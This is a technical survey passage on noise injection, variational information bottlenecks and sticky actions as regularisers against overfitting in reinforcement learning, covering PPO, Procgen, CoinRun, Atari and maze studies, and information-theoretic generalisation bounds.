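# Noise injection and information bottlenecks as regularisers against overfitting in reinforcement learning

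## How reinforcement learning agents overfit, and how noise limits information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. The environment is usually a simulator or a game, and the agent often trains on a limited number of versions, such as two hundred layouts of a maze game. An agent can score almost perfectly on those layouts and fail on a new one. Researchers call this overfitting. A regulariser is anything they add to training to improve performance on unseen cases.

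Noise injection regularises an agent by adding randomness during training, for instance to its starting position, its actions or the images it receives. An information bottleneck regularises it by limiting how much of an observation can influence its decisions. Noise destroys information, so the usual way to build a bottleneck into a neural network is to make one of its layers noisy.

### Policies, returns and PPO

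At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. In the work covered here, the policy is a neural network.

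A reinforcement learning agent learns from rollouts, which are stretches of play that the program records for training. The version of the policy that plays is called the rollout policy. The agent therefore produces its own data, unlike an image classifier, which learns from existing pictures. As a result, randomness inside the policy also changes the data the agent learns from.

Many methods add a critic, a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. Comparing that estimate with what actually happened gives an action's advantage, which is positive if the outcome was better than the estimate. Actor-critic methods make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

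A common actor-critic method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between collecting rollouts and making several passes of updates over them. Reusing the same data many times can change the policy destructively, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each recorded action and maximises the average of

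$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with positive advantage had probability 0.25 during the rollout. Once its probability passes 0.30, the objective gives no further credit for raising it. This removes an incentive and nothing more: as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping sets no hard limit on how far the policy moves. The full objective also trains the critic and usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action random. One of the complaints that Schulman and colleagues had about PPO's predecessor was that it did not work with networks containing internal noise.

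### Levels and the generalisation gap

A level, or context, is one specific environment, such as a maze with a particular layout or a simulation with particular masses and friction coefficients. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a context $c$ determines the rewards, dynamics, starting states and observations, and stays the same for a whole episode. A distribution $p(c)$ describes how likely each level is. The experimenter draws some levels for training and keeps others for testing. Procgen is a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program from numerical seeds. Its standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels per game and test on the full distribution.

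If $R_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $R_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ are a policy's average returns on the two sets, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

The test is zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the test levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested agents this way on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and drew the test levels from the same generator. With one standard network, overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

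An agent can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly on test levels. An agent that acts at random does equally badly on training and test levels, so its gap is near zero. A regulariser can also shrink the gap merely by making the agent worse at its training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap as a supplement to test return, not a replacement for it.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares agents' returns on training and unseen levels with those of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. In the Procgen game heist, PPO agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels, and the random policy scored 3.15. Longer training raised the return on heist's training levels to 6.94, well above chance, but did not change the return on unseen levels. Keshari also found that the result can depend on how actions are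 chosen during testing. In miner, drawing actions from the policy's probabilities gave 5.93 on unseen levels, while always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, below the random policy's 1.17. Anyone comparing agents with different amounts of randomness in their behaviour therefore has to fix this rule first.

### Memorised levels and incidental features

An agent can fail on new levels because it has memorised what to do in the old ones. In a deterministic game, where the same actions always lead to the same outcome, it doesn't need to look at the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm called Brute that searches for good sequences of actions while ignoring the screen. In a 2015 comparison, Brute outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

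Neural network agents that take the screen as input also memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues placed agents in grid mazes containing rewarding and penalising objects, then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The flips stayed the same each time a level was repeated but followed no rule across levels, so nothing learned from them could help in a new maze. Agents with small training sets still reached nearly the best possible training return, which they could do only by recognising each maze and recalling which of its objects gave rewards.

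Agents also overfit by relying on incidental features of the observation. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) named this problem and reported an example from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward by moving right. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. Both change as Sonic advances, so in the training levels they indicate how far along he is. An agent that received only the scoreboard still trained to the target reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training only removed information, yet it modestly raised the return on unseen levels, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, against a standard deviation between runs of about 40.

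To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues write the observation in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the game, $f$ extracts features that mean the same thing in every level, $g_\theta$ produces features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, and $h$ combines the two. The dynamics don't change between levels, so the best action in a given state is always the same and there is no level-specific solution to memorise. The agent can overfit only by inferring the state from $g_\theta$. In a linear version of the problem, $f$ supplies 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ supplies 1,000. Within a single training level, both describe the state accurately, and any weighted mixture of them yields an optimal policy. Only the mixture that ignores $g_\theta$ remains optimal when the level changes. The generalisation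 gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of features from $g_\theta$.

In an ordinary game the two problems overlap, because a background texture can identify a level and also correlate with progress. In both problems, some of the information in the observation is harmful.

### New levels, corrupted observations and changed physics

"Generalisation" and "robustness" cover several kinds of test, and an agent can pass one while failing another. A zero-shot test measures whether the agent's behaviour carries over to new levels drawn from the training distribution. A corruption test keeps the task the same but degrades the agent's inputs. A third kind changes the environment's physics.

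Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran new-level and corruption tests on the same agents. In their Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on a random seed. Returns are negative, and values nearer zero are better.

| Training seeds | Unseen seeds, clean observations | Unseen seeds, noise of variance 0.2 |
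|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −93.7 |

Training on five seeds was nearly enough for the agent to handle new box positions, but it gave almost no protection against noisy sensors. Under noise, the five-seed agent did worse than the badly overfitted one-seed agent did with clean observations.

For changes in physics, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes interpolation, where the test parameters resemble those in training, from extrapolation, where they differ from any in training. If mass and friction already vary during training, an interpolation test is equivalent to a test on new levels. The test is harder for an agent trained in only one setting. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents trained in a single fixed environment kept improving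 there, but their returns stayed low in environments with different mass, friction or gravity. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which the experimenter can disrupt the observed state, reward, action or environment.

An agent trained on blurred images may cope better with them simply because it has practised on them. Such an improvement is little evidence that noise works as a regulariser that helps the agent on new levels.

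### Where noise can enter

| Where the noise enters | Example | What it hides from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A random number of idle steps before the agent takes control | Where it stands at a given time step, so that a memorised sequence of actions misfires |
| Action | Sticky actions: the environment sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the chosen one | Where it will be after its next few choices |
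| Dynamics | Random pushes on a simulated robot | The exact consequence of an action |
| Observation | Random numbers added to sensor readings, or coloured rectangles pasted over an image | Detail in the input, useful and incidental alike |
| Hidden layer | Dropout, which sets randomly selected internal activations to zero | Part of the network's own summary of the input |

Noise in starting states, actions and dynamics makes the future harder to predict but leaves the current observation intact. In a maze with sticky actions, for example, an agent still receives a clean picture of the maze. Brute would fail there because it replays a fixed sequence of moves, but a neural network with enough capacity could still recognise the layout and recall the right move for every square.

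Noise in the observation or in a hidden layer acts on the path from observation to action. It can blur the features that identify a level, along with all other information on that path. Unless the experimenter switches it off during rollouts, hidden-layer noise also acts as action noise, making the agent's behaviour more erratic.

### How noise caps information

Mutual information puts a number on this blurring. For two random quantities $X$ and $Z$ it is

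$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right],$$

the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural logarithms give nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If $Z$ has nothing to do with $X$, the value is zero. If $Z$ reveals which of 200 equally likely training levels the agent is in, it carries $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits about the level.

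A related quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ lies from a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is an average KL divergence. It measures how far, on average, the distribution of $Z$ for a particular $x$ is from the distribution of $Z$ over all $x$.

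The simplest noisy layer adds a random number to a signal. Let $X$ have variance 1, and let $Z = X + N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Information theorists call this a Gaussian channel. It obeys

$$I(X;Z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with equality when the signal is Gaussian too. The same expression, one half the logarithm of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio, appears in the treatment of Gaussian sources by Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*. With noise of variance 1 the cap is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bit, too little to settle a single yes-or-no question reliably. With noise of variance 0.01 it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 101 \approx 3.3$ bits, about what it takes to name one of ten alternatives. No later layer can win back what the noise has removed, however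 large that layer is.

An agent can get around this cap in two ways. Its network can multiply the signal by ten before the noise is added, which raises the signal's variance to 100, so noise of variance 1 again lets through 3.3 bits. An agent with memory can also average repeated observations. If the signal doesn't change, 100 observations, each with independent noise of variance 1, give as much information as one observation with noise of variance 0.01. Noise of a fixed size therefore guarantees little unless something also limits the size of the signal.

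### The variational information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general principle for summarising data. Given an input $X$ and a target $Y$ that one wants to predict, the task is to find a code $Z$, computed from $X$, that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

The code should contain much information about the target and little about the input, and a larger $\beta$ makes the bottleneck tighter. Some papers attach $\beta$ to the other term, which reverses its effect. In reinforcement learning, $X$ is the observation and there is no label $Y$, so an objective built on actions and their advantages replaces the prediction term. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) derives a form of this objective for actor-critic agents.

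Calculating $I(Z;X)$ for a neural network is the hard part, because it requires $p(z)$, the distribution of codes averaged over every possible input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a simple stand-in $r(z)$, called the prior, for which they used $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$: independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The effect of the swap follows from an identity:

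$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(Z;X) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is always at least as large as the mutual information. Pushing it down forces the information down with it. The price of the approximation is the last term, which is also the amount by which the left side overstates the information. Training then minimises

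$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the part of the network that predicts the target from the code. This is the variational information bottleneck, or VIB.

The encoder, the part of the network that produces the code, outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each dimension of $Z$, and the program draws the code at random from that distribution. A random draw blocks the usual method of training, which needs to know how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would have changed the outcome. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round this with the reparameterisation trick. The program first draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, with no reference to the network, and then computes

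$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

For a given $\varepsilon$ the code is now an ordinary smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and gradients pass through it.

With Gaussian codes and this prior, the information penalty also has an exact formula. One dimension costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right) \text{ nats}.$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) \approx 0.82$ nats, or about 1.2 bits. Of this, 0.5 nats comes from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 nats from making the code more precise than the prior. The $\mu^2$ term keeps the network from amplifying its signal to drown out the noise, because larger means now raise the penalty. A dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input adds no penalty and carries no information. Alemi and colleagues obtained good results on handwritten digits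 with $\beta = 0.001$. With that weight, the example dimension adds about 0.0008 to the loss, so it is worth keeping only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that.

Whether this kind of compression should improve performance on unseen cases is a question for learning theory, but VIB already differs from fixed noise in how the noise is set. Gaussian noise on a *Sonic* screen blurs the timer and the oncoming enemies equally, because the experimenter sets its strength without knowing which pixels matter. A VIB encoder learns how much noise to add to each dimension for each observation. It can obscure one feature completely and transmit another almost cleanly, without anyone specifying in advance which parts of the input are irrelevant. However, what it keeps depends on which features help the agent get reward during training. A timer takes few bits to encode, and on *Sonic*'s training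 levels it was enough to get the full target reward, so an encoder trained to limit information could well keep the timer and discard the enemies.

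## Why noise and compression should help: the theory from supervised learning

Most of the theory behind noise injection and information bottlenecks comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict targets from a fixed set of examples. Noise should help because it makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. A bottleneck should help because a short code leaves little room for storing individual examples. Both arguments rest on assumptions that do not hold in reinforcement learning.

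### Input noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take a linear model that predicts a target $t$ as $w \cdot x$, and add noise $\xi$ to its input. The components of the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi) - t)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - t)^2 + 2(w\cdot x - t)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - t)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

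The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. On average, then, training on noisy inputs is the same as ridge regression on clean inputs, with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared norm of the weights. For a linear model, this equivalence is exact however large the noise.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. If the noise is small, the value, slope and curvature of the network's output $f$ at $x$ are enough to approximate $f(x+\xi)$, and the average error becomes

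$$(f(x)-t)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop showed that it is negligible near the optimum. The function with the lowest squared error gives the average target for each input, so near the optimum $f(x)-t$ averages to almost zero and the curvature term shrinks to order $\sigma^4$. That leaves the clean error plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared slopes, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a family of penalties that favour smooth functions. Bishop derived a similar penalty for networks that output probabilities, as a policy does. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also describes Gaussian noise as a penalty on first derivatives.

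Smoothness discourages memorisation because a network that fits each training example separately, including its accidental details, usually has to change its output sharply between nearby inputs.

The approximation fails when the noise is large compared with the distance over which $f$ changes. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so the formula gives almost no penalty, even though noise can push inputs across the jump and cause large errors. Bishop also assumed plenty of data, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and noise that is uncorrelated between input dimensions. A coloured rectangle pasted over an image, for example, is large noise that is correlated across pixels.

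The effect of larger noise is easier to understand as a change to the target. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, found that the network in effect learns the original target convolved with the noise distribution, which averages the target over each input's neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood includes both the edge of a pit and the safe ground beside it, the averaged target suits neither. Reed, Marks and Oh also noted that training needs many more presentations of the data to average out the noise.

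Independent pixel noise also creates a problem for agents that see images. It discourages them from using small, faint details, whether or not those details matter to the task, but hardly discourages them from using a level's overall colour scheme. Suppose a background tint raises 1,000 pixels by one unit and an approaching enemy raises 10 pixels by one unit. A linear model can respond to the tint with a weight of 0.001 on each of its pixels, which gives a squared norm of 0.001. To respond equally strongly to the enemy, it needs a weight of 0.1 on each of the enemy's pixels, which gives a squared norm of 0.1. The noise therefore penalises reliance on the enemy a hundred times as heavily as reliance on the background.

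### Short codes and memorised examples

The argument for bottlenecks starts from counting. Suppose a fixed encoder turns each input into one of $2^k$ codes, and a decoder assigns a yes or no to each code. There are $2^{2^k}$ possible decoders. A standard argument then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent examples, no decoder's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than

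$$\sqrt{\frac{2^k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a 3-bit code limits the generalisation gap to about 0.065, while a 10-bit code limits it only to about 0.60, which is close to no guarantee. A 3-bit code has only eight values, so many examples have to share a value, and the decoder must give the same answer for all the examples that share one.

A 2019 conjecture replaced $k$ with the mutual information $I(X;Z)$. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger version for a fixed encoder in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* Their bound grows with the number of bits rather than with 2 raised to that number, so for 10 bits the relevant quantity is about 10 instead of the conjecture's 1,024.

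But an encoder normally learns from the same examples as the decoder, and in that case a short code does not guarantee generalisation. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an encoder that memorises the training labels and still counts as highly compressive. Similarly, in a maze with four possible moves, an agent's encoder could recognise the layout, look up the memorised move and pass on only that move. The code would need at most two bits, but the agent would be useless in a new maze.

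Kawaguchi and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a term for the encoder. Without constants and logarithmic factors, their main theorem gives, with high probability,

$$\Delta \lesssim \min_l \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z_l \mid Y) + I(\phi_l;S) + 1}{n}}.$$

- $\Delta$ is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples, and $n$ is the number of training examples. Four times as many examples halve the bound if the information terms stay the same.
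- $I(X;Z_l \mid Y)$, the code term, is the information that the code at layer $l$ carries about the input beyond what the label $Y$ already gives away. A code that reveals only the correct label scores zero.
- $I(\phi_l;S)$, the encoder term, is the information that the encoder $\phi_l$, meaning the network up to layer $l$, holds about the training set $S$. It is large if a different sample of examples would have produced a noticeably different encoder.
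- The minimum means that one layer with a small total is enough.

A variational information bottleneck reduces $I(X;Z)$ and therefore the code term. It does not directly limit the encoder term and may raise it, because an encoder fitted closely to the training set can discard more of the input. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe this trade-off. The memorising maze agent is the extreme case, with a tiny code term and a very large encoder term. Training the encoder beforehand on separate data avoids much of the problem.

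They also caution that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and a network's actual error can be far lower. For example, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that reversible networks generalise about as well as the best conventional designs, even though they discard so little that the input can be reconstructed from their inner layers.

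### Information in the weights

An older family of bounds depends only on $I(W;S)$, the information that the trained weights hold about the dataset. The theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues reduces to a bound of this kind at the output layer, where the code term disappears because no trainable decoder follows.

$I(X;Z)$ and $I(W;S)$ measure different things. $I(X;Z)$ is the information that a fixed, trained network's code carries about a fresh input. $I(W;S)$ measures how much the learned weights would depend on the training set if a new one were drawn. An untrained network that copies its input into its code has the largest possible $I(X;Z)$ and an $I(W;S)$ of zero. The memorising maze agent has a low $I(X;Z)$ and a high $I(W;S)$.

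*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) argued that limiting the information in the weights also makes the representation ignore irrelevant variation in the input. Kawaguchi and colleagues object that the quantity in that argument depends only on the variance of noise multiplied into the weights after training, so it is not really information about the dataset. When that variance is set to 1, the quantity is zero regardless of what the network has memorised.

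Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the encoder term can't exceed the average number of bits needed to write down the network's parameters, so a network with a short description has a small encoder term. Since nobody knows the shortest description of a large network, they use a substitute called prequential regret. They train a network on a first block of data, record its loss when predicting the labels of the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. The regret is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the training set.

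Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, varying the network depth, batch size and weight penalty. Yang and colleagues later trained 540 networks over the same grid of settings and compared how well each measure tracked the gap between test and training loss.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap in loss |
|---|---|
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 |
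| Code term alone | 0.71 |
| Code term plus encoder term | 0.84 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 |

The low figure for the weights is probably due largely to the difficulty of estimating that quantity, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, adding the encoder term improved on the code term alone, as expected from the theorem. These are correlations among networks trained on a single dataset, so they don't establish that reducing any of the measures would shrink the gap.

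### Do deep networks compress by themselves?

For several years, the best-known argument for bottlenecks was that ordinary training already creates them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and tracked the mutual information between each layer and the input. This information rose while the network fitted the labels, then fell slowly for most of training. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data, and believed it to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. The result was surprising because the ordinary training loss has no term that rewards compression, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out.

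Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and traced the fall to the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, so more units sit at one of these ends as the weights grow. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had estimated information by sorting each unit's activity into 30 bins, and by that measure a unit that is always at one end or the other carries only about one bit. With ReLU, the more common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the information rose throughout. The tanh networks compressed just as much when Saxe and colleagues trained them on the full dataset at every update, which removes the randomness of the batches.

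They also found no consistent link between compression and generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data overfitted despite compressing, and linear networks that showed no compression generalised well in one setting and badly in another.

Much of the disagreement is about measurement. In a network without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is usually infinite, so any finite estimate depends on the bins or noise the analyst adds. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated it wrongly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose units could take only a limited number of values, so that they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh and none did with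 ReLU. So the original finding wasn't just an artefact of the bins, but it isn't a general law of deep learning. Later work hasn't settled the question. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that some ReLU networks compress and others don't, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases after changing the definition of the bottleneck.

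An explicit penalty can reduce mutual information whether or not gradient descent would do so unaided. A variational bottleneck adds noise to the network, which keeps the mutual information finite, and the penalty then lowers it. Saxe and colleagues don't rule out such methods, but their doubts about the link between compression and generalisation still apply. In one of their experiments, 30 inputs mattered to the task and 70 were pure noise. The network's information about the 70 noise inputs fell after an initial rise, as it should have, while its total information about the input increased. A penalty on total information penalises useful and useless bits alike.

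Adilova and colleagues examined explicit bottlenecks as part of a study of about 500 networks, using a close relative of VIB in which the prior depends on the class label. Networks with the tightest bottlenecks underfitted, and those with very loose ones could overfit. When codes carried less information, images of the same class often received less similar codes, the opposite of what one would hope compression does. A code can carry little information because the encoder has grouped similar inputs together or merely because the code is very noisy, and the number of bits doesn't distinguish the two cases.

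### What changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no label $Y$, so the code term has no direct counterpart there. The nearest equivalent to a label is the best action, which the agent doesn't know during training. If the agent can't tell from the observation which level it is in, there may be no single best action to encode, and acting at random can be the right response. Bishop's result fits the critic better, since critics usually learn by minimising squared error. But the critic's target is the return of the current policy, which shifts whenever the policy changes.

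The policy also generates its own data, whereas both theories assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph a classifier receives next, but an agent that takes a wrong turn in a new maze may end up somewhere unlike anything in its training and then make further mistakes. A small gap in the loss per decision therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in the return.

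Finally, the examples are not independent. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and all the frames from one level share its layout and colours. Counting bits frame by frame therefore penalises the agent repeatedly for encoding the same wall, which is why robust predictable control, a method from 2021, counts them over whole sequences. The dependence also reduces the effective $n$. If an agent collects a million frames from 200 levels and must generalise to new levels, the independent draws are the levels, so $n$ is closer to 200. A bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is then about 70 times looser than it would be with a million independent frames.

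The CoinRun and heist results fit this reasoning: adding levels reduced overfitting, whereas longer training on the same levels didn't help on new ones.

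## Mazes and CoinRun: do random starts and random actions stop memorisation?

Researchers first added randomness to Atari games to catch programs that memorise sequences of moves, and it works well for that. It is less clear whether randomness also stops a neural network from memorising whole levels. Random starts and random actions mostly failed to do so in a 2018 study of mazes, but in a study of CoinRun later that year, random actions improved performance on unseen levels more than any standard regulariser.

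### Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator that lets programs play Atari 2600 games. Originally, each game always started from the same state, and almost all the games were deterministic. This is why Brute, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, could do so well without looking at the screen. Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried, with a branch for each action. Since nothing is random, a single try is enough to learn what an action does at a given point. Brute replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

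One countermeasure is to vary the starting state. The agent either begins with a random number of idle steps (no-op starts) or takes over partway through a recorded human game (human starts). According to Machado and colleagues, neither method defeats Brute, because the game is still deterministic after the start. In some games, such as *Freeway*, idle steps don't meaningfully change the start. Human starts also make scores hard to compare, since an agent that joins a game of *Pong* late can no longer score the full 21 points.

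Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at time $t$, the environment executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues recommend $\varsigma = 0.25$. At that setting, a memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, has a chance of $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent, of running as planned. An agent that watches the screen can correct for repeated actions. Sticky actions are also less disruptive than replacing the chosen action with a random one. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off it, one random move can be fatal. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to stand still before it lands on an edge, and will probably stop in time.

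To test this, Machado and colleagues ran Brute and the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action, on five games with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
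| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute lost more than 60 per cent of its score in every game, even though this version could estimate outcome probabilities. DQN's scores changed by 11 per cent at most.

Random perturbations can also regularise against this kind of memorisation. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 comparison by Hausknecht and Stone of two agents with evolved neural networks on 61 Atari games. The agent trained with some randomness scored lower in deterministic games than the agent that had memorised them, but its performance held up better when the games became random.

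DQN's stable scores show that it reacts to the screen, but not that it could play a level it had never seen. The Atari experiments had no unseen levels, so they could not test whether DQN had memorised the levels it trained on.

### Mazes with random rewards

The maze study by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used separate training and test levels. Each maze contains five objects. In the ordinary version, two give +1 each, two give −1 each, and the fifth is a key that gives 0.1 and ends the episode, so the best possible total is 2.1. An agent that runs out of time after 200 steps loses 1 point. The simplest mazes are empty 9 × 9 rooms. Two harder kinds are 13 × 13, one with scattered blocks and the other with walls that form tunnels. The agent receives a clean map of the whole maze, with walls, objects and its own position in separate layers.

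Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels using A3C, an actor-critic method in which several workers play their own copies of the game and update a shared network. They ran 20 training jobs for each setting and reported the ones that did best on the training levels. This is a reasonable way to measure how much an agent can memorise, but it may have left out runs that generalised better.

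They also trained agents on the mazes with randomly flipped reward signs, where a good training score proves memorisation. The test levels kept their ordinary rewards. The scores below are for the empty rooms, without random starts or sticky actions:

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: unseen | Random signs: training | Random signs: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
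| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, the training score is a perfect 2.1 in every row, so it doesn't predict how the agent will do in a new maze. With random signs, agents memorised 1,000 levels almost perfectly. Memorising the signs takes about five bits per level, so 1,000 levels require only about 5,000 bits. At 10,000 levels the agents began to run out of capacity, but they still scored 1.2, far above an untrained agent's negative score.

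All these agents already behaved somewhat randomly, because they drew their actions from the policy's probabilities and their training included an entropy bonus. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then added random starts, which put the agent on a random square of the same maze, and sticky actions with a probability of 25 per cent.

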